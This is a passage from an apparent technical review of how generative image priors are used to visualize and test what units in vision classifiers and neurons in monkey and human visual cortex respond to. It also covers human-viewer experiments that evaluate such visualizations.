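Here r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_diff between photographs of different classes, and r_gen between a generated image and photographs of its class. A value of 1 means the generated image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other. The value was roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues argue from this that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

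They recommend the comparison as a check on new methods, and note that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. With a strong prior, passing means very little, because an ordinary diffusion sample for the prompt "cat" should come close to 1 for the "cat" output even though it was made without using the network.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for units in neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and which images produce them can't guarantee better predictions on other images than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. For example, let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1 and represent how much of a bird and of a branch an image contains. One unit's activation is 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, and another's is 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units have a maximum of 1 when the bird and the branch are fully present, and a minimum of 0 when both are absent. But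 for an image with the bird fully present and no branch, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1.

The tilted distribution contains more information than the maximum. Rearranging its definition gives

s(x) = [log q_β(x) − log p(x) + log Z(β)] / β,

so anyone who knew p and q_β exactly could recover the unit's activation on every possible photograph, up to a constant. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform under the prior, and β = 5, samples for the bird unit average 0.79 for birds and 0.54 for branches. For the branch unit the averages are reversed. Sampling therefore separates two units that maximization can't. A researcher who looks at four samples is still far from knowing the whole distribution, though, and a correlation between birds and branches in the prior would make the two sets of samples more alike.

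### Differences between classifiers and unwanted cues

DiG-IN can also generate images on which two classifiers disagree. Augustin and colleagues used it to compare a ConvNeXt classifier trained on ImageNet with a CLIP model that labels an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. They optimized the images to maximize CLIP's confidence in a class minus ConvNeXt's. In the resulting images, CLIP classified waffles as a "waffle iron", stone bridges as a "steel arch bridge", a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" against a starry background as a "space bar". CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name without accounting for how they fit together.

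Stable Diffusion might have caused some of this, because its text encoder comes from another CLIP model. Before any optimization, CLIP assigned confidences of 0.71 and 0.86 to two of its pictures for the prompt "a photograph of a steel arch bridge", while ConvNeXt assigned them almost zero. The generator may share CLIP's error about the name, which would make this kind of error easy to find and others harder.

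Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for the same errors in LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images, with searches such as "an image of an arch bridge". Many of the results for arch bridges and wooden tables confirmed the errors. ConvNeXt also gave some waffle photographs a high confidence for "waffle iron", so that error was not unique to CLIP. Only a few images fitted the "space bar" case. The search tool uses CLIP, so it favours images that CLIP matches strongly to the search phrase. Its results confirm that the errors occur in real images but are a poor guide to how often they occur.

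ImageNet's own photographs give a better estimate of how often one of the errors occurs. CLIP labelled seven of the 50 validation photographs of viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges. This is the strongest confirmation in the study, since neither Stable Diffusion nor the search tool chose the photographs. Augustin and colleagues then edited some of the misclassified photographs until CLIP labelled them as viaducts. The edits changed the shape of the arches, which suggests that CLIP relies on that shape to distinguish the two classes. Sorting unedited photographs of bridges by arch shape would test this directly.

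The same method reproduced a known difference between an ordinary classifier and one trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. Images that only the robust classifier recognized kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Reversing the objective with the same prior produced richer textures and changed shapes. The contrast must therefore come from the classifiers, even though diffusion models tend to give cartoon-like images a high density.

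Augustin and colleagues studied single neurons by editing the background of photographs while trying to preserve the object. One neuron contributes to the class "fiddler crab", and an earlier study had labelled it as responding to the background. Raising its activation added sand to the photographs, and lowering it removed the sand. In six photographs, the edit that lowered the activation reduced the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from between 0.86 and 0.99 to between 0.00 and 0.34, although the crab was still there. Similar edits linked another neuron to the dry grass around prairie chickens.

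This evidence is less direct than a test on unedited photographs, because the edit may have changed other things that affect the classifier. Raising a background neuron's activation didn't always increase confidence in its class. In one photograph of an alligator, it reduced the confidence in "American alligator" from 0.60 to 0.07.

Heatmaps supported the distinction between background and object neurons. For four neurons labelled as background detectors, 77% to 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for four object neurons. Augustin and colleagues note that the method inflates both sets of figures by preserving the object and putting the changes in the background. The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

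Augustin and colleagues also added a suspected cue to photographs of other things. They altered a photograph of a grey whale to increase a pattern associated with "fireboat", which earlier work had identified as a jet of water, and the confidence in "fireboat" rose from 0.00 to 0.97. With a photograph of a pirate ship, it rose from 0.22 to 0.99. They report that the original object remained and the edit added only the cue, although the prior could have added a fireboat along with the jet, as it might add a branch along with a bird.

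### Recovering known biases

DEXTER searches for words that make Stable Diffusion generate images of a chosen class. Carnemolla and colleagues tested it on datasets with documented biases. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. For waterbirds, DEXTER returned "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and for landbirds "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". None of these words names a bird, and the search didn't start from the class name, so the result fits the known bias well. However, Stable Diffusion may have added gulls to its pictures of the sea. Testing the classifier on photographs of empty water would show whether the background is enough.

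The published benchmark is a less direct test of the words. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training photographs into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and then trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, up from 62.6% with ordinary training. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blonde hair and few of the blonde people are men, it was 91.3%, up from 47.7%.

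The CelebA result is slightly better than those of the competing methods, but the same kind of training with the true group labels reached only 90.0%. No set of words can describe the groups more accurately than the true labels, so small differences at this level don't measure the quality of the words. DEXTER's words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", two of which have nothing to do with the bias.

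In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues deliberately biased the training data. They trained classifiers to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using face photographs balanced across seven demographic groups. In one version of the data, men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older ones. The other version had equal numbers of men and women in each age group. A language model then wrote a report on each class from captions of 50 generated images.

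All four reports were right about whether the class was biased. But those on the biased classifier also listed biases that nobody had planted, such as a preference for certain skin tones, and the report on the younger class mentioned skin tone before the imbalance between men and women. The classifier may have had this preference, but it could also come from the way Stable Diffusion tends to generate faces. Writing a report on faces generated without any classifier would help distinguish these explanations.

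Carnemolla and colleagues also compared each report with one that the same procedure produced from the training photographs. Text similarity scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. Reports with the same structure and subject would probably be similar anyway, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the similarity between the reports on the biased and unbiased classifiers.

A shared prior also complicates comparisons between networks. DEXTER labelled the ImageNet class "ballplayer" as biased in all four classifiers tested, and Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the dataset. But Stable Diffusion generated all four sets of images. If it nearly always draws a baseball player on a field, every report could mention the field regardless of what the classifiers had learned.

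### Testing a description by drawing it

Generated images can also be used to test descriptions of what a unit responds to. In *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024), a text-to-image model generates images from a proposed description, and the unit's activation on those images indicates whether the description is right. The test is separate from the method that produced the description, and it works for things that are rare in any collection of photographs.

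Carnemolla and colleagues used a similar test to see whether the language model had invented the features in DEXTER's reports. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, they added the main visual cue from the report to a prompt with the class name. Across 100 images per class, the average share that the classifier recognized rose from 64.7% to 81.1% (the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 7.4 to 25.2 percentage points). The share rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed at 100% for the other seven. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing lowered the share by 17 percentage points.

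The average increase is convincing, but its cause is less clear. The largest gain, 81 points, was for "miniskirt", so the class name alone had worked at most 19% of the time. The classifier may rely on the added cue, or the cue may only have made Stable Diffusion draw the skirt more prominently. Cues from other classes' reports would have been a useful control, as would photographs with and without each cue. The test also used the same Stable Diffusion model that had generated the images behind the reports, so any unusual association in that model could affect both the reports and the test.

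A poor prior can make this kind of test reject a true description. If a share π of the drawings show what the description refers to, the mean activation is

π·a + (1 − π)·b,

where a is the average activation on those drawings and b is the average on the rest. If a unit has activation 10 on the right content and 0 on everything else, a true description gets 10 when every drawing is correct and 0 when none is. A false description whose drawings happen to contain the right content 30% of the time gets 3, and would beat a true description that the model can't draw.

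Augustin and colleagues found a real case of this when they tried to turn a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel into a Clumber, another breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word "Clumber" with a dog, and it generated a person. The classifier's confidence in "clumber" was 0.00, and optimization raised it only to 0.03. A test using these images would have rejected "Clumber" as a description of the classifier's output, although that description is exactly right.

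Low activation can also mean that a description is too broad. For one neuron in the study, "water" was the best of the proposed words, but two of Stable Diffusion's pictures for it had activations of only 0.02 and 2.12. Two training photographs reached 7.95 and 7.24, and two images optimized with DiG-IN reached 17.61 and 16.42. The neuron responds to a particular kind of water, which the prompt didn't specify. A more precise description might have helped, but a better generator wouldn't have, because Stable Diffusion already draws water well.

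A low activation could mean that the description is false, that it is too vague, or that the generator failed to draw what it describes. Researchers can check whether the generated images match the description, then measure the unit's response to photographs that match it. If the unit responds strongly to the photographs but not to the generated images, the problem lies in the generator.

A wrong description can also score well. Suppose a unit has activation 10 for birds and 0 for everything else, and the proposed description is "branch". If 60% of the drawings of branches also contain a bird, the mean activation is 6, and the description looks fairly good. Leaving out the drawings with birds would reduce the mean to 0.

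## Recordings from visual cortex

Some neuroscientists now use the same generative models to search for images that single neurons respond to. They can't compute a biological neuron's gradient, so they either search by trial and error or train an encoding model to predict the neuron's responses and follow that model's gradient. They can then show the images to the animal or person and measure the real response.

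An encoding model has errors of its own. Let s(x) be the neuron's true activation, here its firing rate, and e(x) the model's error. The tilted distribution for the predicted activation is then proportional to

p(x)·exp(β·[s(x) + e(x)]) = [p(x)·exp(β·e(x))]·exp(β·s(x)).

The error acts as a change of prior, and its effect grows with the guidance strength β. Suppose s and e are independent and follow the same normal distribution across photographs, with mean 0. Images with a mean predicted activation of 5 then have a mean true activation of only 2.5. Recording from the neuron reveals this shortfall, but it doesn't solve the problem of birds and branches appearing together.

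### Firing rates in place of a gradient

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched the latent space of DeePSim, the generator behind DGN-AM, without an encoding model. All their main results are measurements from monkeys. Each search began with 40 codes for random grey textures. They showed each image for a tenth of a second and counted the spikes that followed. They kept the ten codes whose images produced the strongest responses, made 30 new ones by mutation and recombination, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds.

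The experiments included 46 searches in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places. The response to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of them, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. In 25 searches, the strongest responses to generated and natural images differed significantly, and the generated image produced the stronger response in all but one. These comparisons used at most 2,550 natural images, so a photograph that produces a stronger response may exist. But when the same method was applied to units of CaffeNet, most of the generated images activated their unit more strongly than any of more than 1.4 million photographs.

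Neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges at particular orientations, so Ponce and colleagues could check the generated images against each recording site's preferred orientation, which they measured separately with striped patterns. In six searches, the orientations in the part of the generated image within the site's receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with this measurement, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

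The generated images also predicted responses to photographs. The researchers ranked photographs by their similarity to a neuron's final image and recorded the neuron's responses to some of them. The most similar photographs excited it more than the others did, and the generated images excited it most. The altered networks built by Geirhos and colleagues would probably fail such a test, since their optimized images are unrelated to their normal responses. However, the researchers measured similarity using the sixth layer of AlexNet, and DeePSim learned to invert the same layer of a close variant. The test therefore doesn't show how well an image from a different generator would have predicted the responses.

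Ponce and colleagues concluded that the images usually contained intact objects with several features in a spatial arrangement, not just separate parts. They based this conclusion on images from a single generator, DeePSim. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), which used the same generator, describes it as more expressive than conventional GANs because codes outside its training can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. Researchers needed a second prior to learn whether the objects came from the neurons or from the way people interpreted DeePSim's images.

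### Two generators at the same recording site

Wang and Ponce ran a DeePSim search and a BigGAN search at the same time. They recorded from V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) in two monkeys. In each session, they picked one site, either a single neuron or a small group, and used its firing rate to guide both searches. They mixed the two sets of images in random order so that a drift in the recording or in the monkey's attention would affect both searches alike. After excluding short or unstable sessions, they had 154 pairs of searches. The table gives the number of searches in which the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds.

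| Area | Pairs of searches | DeePSim succeeded | BigGAN succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

This criterion puts BigGAN at a disadvantage because its first images excited the sites more than DeePSim's did in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. But the final firing rates show a similar pattern. DeePSim's optimized images excited the sites more than BigGAN's in V1 and V4, and about equally in PIT. At sites where both searches succeeded, DeePSim reached 0.90 of the site's maximum in V4 and BigGAN reached 0.78, while both reached 0.82 in PIT.

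The V1 result is less certain because it comes from only ten sessions. With no successes in ten, the true success rate could still be as high as about 30%. Both searches did succeed at two of the V1 sites under a looser statistical threshold.

Unlike the artificial networks that Wang and Ponce tested, where DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, PIT allows the two priors to be compared at matched activation. At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass, but the firing rates for the two sets of images did not differ significantly.

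A researcher using only DeePSim might have called this site a texture detector, while one using only BigGAN might have called it a bird detector. Neither label explains why both images work equally well. Wang and Ponce point out that the bird's neck has a curved edge like the one in the DeePSim image, so the site may respond to that edge. In John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang says that labels such as "cat neuron" can be useful but also a trap.

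A poorly matched generator can also make a neuron look unselective. If the researchers had used only BigGAN in V1, they might have concluded that nothing in particular excited those sites, but DeePSim found images that excited all ten much more strongly.

### How much the paired images share

To test whether the shared features were local, Wang and Ponce estimated which parts of the images mattered. For each search, they divided AlexNet's activations into a 13 by 13 grid and mapped how well the activations at each position predicted the site's firing rate. The maps from the two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites.

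The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, and some of it may come from location alone. Each site responds to only one part of the visual field, which is the same for both of its searches but may differ between sites. The maps could therefore match in where the important region is, even if its content differs. Comparing only sites that respond to the same part of the visual field would help rule this out.

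Whole images that DeePSim and BigGAN produced for the same site were hardly more alike than those they produced for different sites. Their average similarity, measured by activations in a recognition network, was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites, with standard deviations of about 0.08. If the values are normally distributed, a same-site pair is more similar than a different-site pair only about 56% of the time. The averages include sessions in which a search failed, which probably makes the difference smaller. Even so, it would be hard to guess from one generator's image what the other produced for the same site.

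Wang and Ponce considered two explanations for such different images. A site could represent several unrelated things, as in superposition, or it could respond to a local feature that appears in both images. They favour the second explanation, though they accept that superposition may occur at some moments in the response. A more direct test would be to place the suspected feature alone in new images and remove it from the old ones.

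At PIT sites, DeePSim's images also produced stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN's produced stronger responses from 110 milliseconds onwards. These differences cancelled out because the searches used the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds. A researcher who used only the early response would have concluded that PIT prefers textures, and one who used only the late response would have concluded that it prefers objects. Two images that produce the same average firing rate can therefore still affect a neuron differently.

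In further experiments with four monkeys, Wang and Ponce tested whether BigGAN searches had reached a peak in firing rate. They changed the final code in small steps along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the firing rate. After searches that reached high firing rates, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weak searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A bell-shaped curve centred on the final image suggests that the search had found the best image along that direction. But this is a peak only among the images BigGAN can make, and DeePSim's results in V4 show that better images can exist outside that set.

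Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators in such experiments to avoid overinterpreting either one architecture's artefacts or priors that suit human viewers. They also suggest extending the approach to diffusion models.

### Diffusion guided by models of V4 neurons

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) had already combined a diffusion model of ImageNet with encoding models of 1,244 V4 neurons in monkeys. Like EnergyDPS, its method computes the activation on a prediction of the clean image at each denoising step. It also rescales the gradient to length 1, so the guidance is equally strong however steeply the activation rises. The generated images therefore don't follow a tilted distribution with a fixed β.

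They did not show these images to monkeys, so all the activations they report for them are predictions. Instead of recording responses, they made the images with one encoding model and tested them on another model of the same neurons. One model used a pre-trained recognition network and assumed that each neuron responds to a fixed position in the image. The other learned entirely from the recordings and used attention, which lets that position change with the image. An image that exploits an error in one model should work less well on the other.

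The study compared guided diffusion with gradient ascent on pixels, which used a blurred gradient as a weak prior. The table gives average predicted activations for 90 neurons whose responses both models predicted reasonably well. Even the tests on the same architecture used separately trained models.

| Model used to make the images | Method | Tested on the same architecture | Tested on the other architecture |
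|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | Gradient ascent | 11.43 | 5.51 |
| Fixed position | Guided diffusion | 11.76 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Gradient ascent | 7.59 | 4.42 |
| Attention | Guided diffusion | 10.56 | 5.50 |

Diffusion raised activation on the other architecture by 19% and 24%, both statistically significant increases. But much of the effect depended on the model. On the attention model, diffusion images reached 10.56 when made with that architecture and 6.53 when made with the fixed-position model. Both models describe the same neurons, so at least one must be wrong about these images. They were also trained on the same recordings, so they may share errors that this test would not detect.

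The case for a natural-image prior is stronger for visual cortex than for an artificial network. An encoding model only approximates a neuron, so its response to faint static may well be an error, and suppressing the static makes the image more likely to excite the real neuron. When a unit in an artificial network responds to static, that response is a fact about the network under study. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues also mention a drawback of adding priors, which is that they can hide a model's biases.

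The colours of the images show how much a prior can add. The encoding models accept only grey images, while the diffusion model produces colour ones, so the method averages the colour channels before computing the activation. The gradient therefore doesn't favour one colour over another of the same average brightness, and the green of a leaf in the original output, for example, comes from the diffusion model.

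Increasing the guidance raised the predicted activation, and reducing it made the images look more natural. Diffusion also took 46 seconds per image on one graphics processor instead of 219. Speed matters in animal experiments because researchers can record from the same neuron for only a limited time and its responses can change.

### BrainDiVE and new brain scans

*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) introduced BrainDiVE, which applies the same idea to regions of the human brain. Its encoding model predicts responses measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The method searches for images that excite regions selective for categories such as faces, places or food. Earlier work had usually identified these regions with hand-picked pictures of isolated objects.

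In 2023, BrainDiVE only predicted how the brain would respond to its images. The study used CLIP to classify the images and asked people to compare those made for two face-selective regions, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area. These checks can show that an image looks like a face, but not that the region responds to it.

Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2025) then reported a new scanning study in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex*, followed by a fuller account in 2026, *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex*. They showed the generated images to 12 new participants. The images activated the regions they were designed to activate, and those regions distinguished between categories more strongly than they did with natural images.

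Because the participants were new, the result can't depend on peculiarities of the people whose scans trained the encoding model. The natural images used for comparison determine how much of the result can be attributed to the diffusion model. Researchers could also use the encoding model to select the photographs with the best predicted results, which would be a stricter baseline than an ordinary collection.

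The generated images also exaggerated certain simple and intermediate visual properties. The 2026 study suggests that the regions are tuned to continuous directions in visual feature space, and not just to categories. But a prior can produce the same exaggeration when a property often appears alongside a category. For example, if faces in photographs tend to have smooth shading, images generated for a region that responds only to faces will exaggerate the shading too. Varying the shading while keeping the face the same would distinguish the two explanations.

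The comparison between the two face regions is more informative because the same diffusion model supplied both sets of images, so the prior alone can't explain a difference in how the regions respond. The scans confirmed that the images could activate the two regions differently, which supports the view that the regions encode different aspects of faces. The study also found a gradual change from back to front within the occipital place area, a region that responds to scenes. The study suggests that this change reflects properties such as distance and whether the scene is indoors.

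### Drawing verbal descriptions of neurons

Some researchers have also used generated images to test verbal descriptions of neurons. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They used encoding models, which they call digital twins, to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the 15 photographs with the highest predicted activation and summarized the captions in a short description. It did the same for the 15 with the lowest, except for neurons that respond to few images and so have little activity to suppress.

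Gemini then turned each description into several prompts, and Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model, generated images from them. Since a description rarely specifies an exact position, the researchers rotated, resized and shifted each image to get the most extreme response. As a control, they adjusted random photographs in the same way. All the responses to the generated images are predictions from the digital twins, which were trained on real recordings.

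| Area | Predicted response, relative to natural images | Neurons that passed with a picture from the description | Neurons that passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
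| V1 | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The 95th percentile is an easy threshold to exceed, since about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs do so. The figures for the descriptions also count each neuron's best picture. Random photographs seem to have had fewer chances, because the better of two unadjusted ones would exceed that threshold for 9.75% of neurons, more than the 8.1% and 8.8% in the control. But luck can't explain the results at the 99th percentile, where reaching 84.4% would take about 185 unadjusted random photographs per neuron.

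A stricter control would use pictures that Imagen generated from other neurons' descriptions. Text-to-image models often produce sharp, high-contrast pictures. If such pictures excite V4 neurons in general, the generator's style could explain part of the gain over random photographs.

For V1, the descriptions mentioned edges, orientation and the fineness of patterns, which agrees with decades of recordings. Descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons worked much less well. Lad and colleagues suggest that words are too coarse to describe such features. Alternatively, the text-to-image model may be unable to draw stripes of an exact width and angle.

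They also tested whether neurons that respond similarly to their preferred photographs respond similarly to pictures generated from the descriptions. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. By this measure, the pictures lose a good deal of information, even though most produce a high predicted activation.

The same digital twin selected the photographs on which each description was based and then scored the new pictures. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, Gemini will describe eyes, Imagen will draw them, and the twin will again predict a high activation. Recording from the neuron while the monkey looks at the pictures would reveal the error.

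One V4 neuron in the study seems to respond to eye-like shapes, at least judging by its digital twin. Imagen generated round, glossy forms with bright highlights, set in skin-like or other organic textures. The predicted activations were high, but the pictures did not fully show that the neuron responds to such shapes against backgrounds of different colours. Eyes in photographs are usually surrounded by skin or fur, so a viewer could easily conclude that the neuron needs both the eye-like shape and the surrounding texture.

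## Experiments with human viewers

An experiment can measure whether viewers find the images that explain a unit clear, for example whether the images all seem to show the same thing, or whether the images help viewers predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. Only the second measure tests whether viewers understand the unit. If the prior puts a branch under every bird, viewers may agree that a bird unit detects birds on branches, and their clarity ratings won't reveal the mistake.

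### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates channels in Inception V1, an older ImageNet classifier. Participants first looked at nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. One photograph's activation was among the highest in a large set of photographs, and the other's was among the lowest.

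The synthetic images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, which uses a hand-built prior. Ten participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with these images as examples, and in 92 ± 2% with real photographs (margins are two standard errors). They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. With no examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

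In a second experiment with 23 people, participants again did better with photographs, scoring 91% against 72%. When they saw only one strongly activating image, the scores were 73% and 64%. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Using channels chosen as especially easy to interpret also made no significant difference in the first experiment.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but it means the test can't show whether a viewer has confused two things that often occur together. Suppose a unit responds only to birds, and birds and branches have a correlation of 0.8 across photographs. One new photograph is three standard deviations above average for birds, and the other is three below. A viewer who wrongly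 thinks the unit detects branches, and always picks the photograph with more branches, would choose wrongly less than once in 100 million trials.

This matters for generative priors because dataset search in effect samples from a truncated distribution of natural images. Viewers' results with the photographs it finds therefore give a rough idea of how well they might do in the same test with images from a very good prior. They would probably do well, partly because those images would have the same correlations as the photographs they had to judge.

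### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder test. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

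Synthetic images should help viewers more in this test if they isolate what the unit responds to. A photograph of a dog shows the eyes and the rest of the face together, whereas an optimized image might show only eyes. A viewer who had seen the optimized image would know that covering the eyes affects the unit most.

The study again used Inception V1 and had 323 crowdsourced participants in total. The main experiment had five groups of 50, and each group saw a different kind of example.

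| Examples shown before the choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images with a hand-built prior | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, or photographs blurred outside one important patch | Between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |

Every kind of example helped significantly, but no kind helped significantly more than another. The synthetic images closed only about a sixth of the gap between 60% and a perfect result. Simple rules that used no examples did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied region.

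Surprisingly, viewers who saw the blurred photographs did no better than those who saw ordinary ones. The one sharp patch was chosen in the same way as the position of the most damaging square, so it showed viewers where to look. Perhaps they couldn't find the same feature in a new picture, or many of the trials were too hard. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdsourced participants. Accuracy also tended to rise when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. If many trials were close to unanswerable, the test could hardly have shown that one kind of image was better than another.

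Even so, photographs helped no more than synthetic images did in this test, despite being more realistic. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a generative prior to do better if it only makes the synthetic images look more like photographs.

Both experiments predate the diffusion methods for explaining units, and they tested one network and one way of making synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for other methods.

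### Later tests of MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues repeated the covering test with MACO, which fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes. They recruited 174 people and used class outputs from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each person saw MACO images, MACO images with unimportant areas masked, images from the older Fourier method, or no examples.

People who saw MACO's images had significantly higher odds of choosing correctly than those who saw the older method's images. The mask made no significant difference. People who saw the older images did not do significantly better than those who saw no examples, although an advantage as small as the seven points in the earlier study could easily go undetected with groups of this size. The vision transformer was significantly harder to predict than the other two networks.

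This is evidence that a better hand-built prior can help people make predictions, but the task is easier for class outputs than for most other units. A viewer who recognizes a shark in the generated image can choose the photograph that shows more of the shark. That works whether the network relies on the fin, the teeth or the whole animal. Giving another group only the words "white shark" would have shown how much the image added to the class name.

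Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark because such methods would inevitably do better on measures of realism. That is a good reason to exclude them from a comparison of realism, but not from a test of prediction, which measures whether viewers choose correctly. They also warn that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well.

Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL, which matches the activations of reference photographs, in two separate studies. In the first, 58 people did three tasks:

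- They rated from 1 to 5 how well generated images matched a class name.
- They rated on the same scale how well images for units inside the network matched photograph patches that strongly activated those units.
- They described generated images in their own words, and a text encoder compared each description with the hidden class name.

VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the description task, the median similarity between people's descriptions and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. These results show that people can recognize what VITAL's images depict. They are weaker evidence about the units, because VITAL builds its images from photographs of the class or from strongly activating patches. The second task therefore measures how closely VITAL's images resemble the kind of pictures it was designed to imitate.

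The second study was a covering test with 42 people. It used four class outputs and nine units inside ResNet50. DeepInversion, another method that matches feature statistics, works only for class outputs.

| Method | Correct, class outputs | Confidence (maximum 3) | Correct, units inside the network | Confidence (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.24% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
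| MACO | 92.86% | 2.51 | 88.89% | 2.14 |
| Older Fourier method | 90.48% | 2.45 | 87.30% | 2.05 |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the units inside the network. If so, VITAL leads MACO by three answers on the class outputs and eight on the internal units. However, nine units are too few to conclude much about a network with thousands.

The older Fourier method's 87% is also far above the 67% that a similar method reached in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, so the trials run by Görgün and colleagues were probably much easier. Görgün and colleagues describe no group that answered without examples, so we can't tell how many of the correct answers people could have given from the photographs alone.

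Neither study included a method with a generative prior. The study of EnergyDPS included such methods, but it asked viewers for descriptions and ratings instead of predictions. These experiments do not show whether a generative prior helps people predict what a unit will do.

### Blinded ratings of images from diffusion models

Zhou and colleagues also had raters compare MACO, EnergyDPS (guided denoising) and DiffExplainer (prompt search) on the 100 DINOv3 features for which they had measured image quality. For each feature and method, raters saw a grid of four generated images without being told which method had made them. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and rated how clear it was. A rating of 1 meant they saw no shared concept or the images were too unclear, and 4 meant the concept was very clear and the images were informative.

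Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Lite, rated the images.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS | Lead of EnergyDPS over MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 | 0.13 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 | 0.34 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 | 2.55 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 | 0.52 |

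All six raters put EnergyDPS first, so its first place is fairly convincing, but the size of its lead over MACO is much less certain. Zhou and colleagues report average human ratings of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. Within rounding, these are the averages for only the first three raters. Including the fourth changes them to 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

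One rater, Human 3, accounts for about three quarters of EnergyDPS's total lead over MACO among the human raters. Human 3 gave almost every MACO grid the lowest rating on the 1-to-4 scale, for an average of 1.02, while Human 1 gave the same grids an average of 2.77. Without Human 3, EnergyDPS's average lead falls from 0.86 to 0.30.

The wording of the scale may explain some of this disagreement, because it combines judgements of how clear the images are and whether they share a concept. A rater could give a grid of rough, repetitive images a 1 because the images are unclear, or a 3 because all four plainly contain the same curve. Sharper images can earn a higher rating even if the shared concept is no easier to identify. Hiding the method names doesn't prevent this, and anyone familiar with the methods could probably recognize them by their style.

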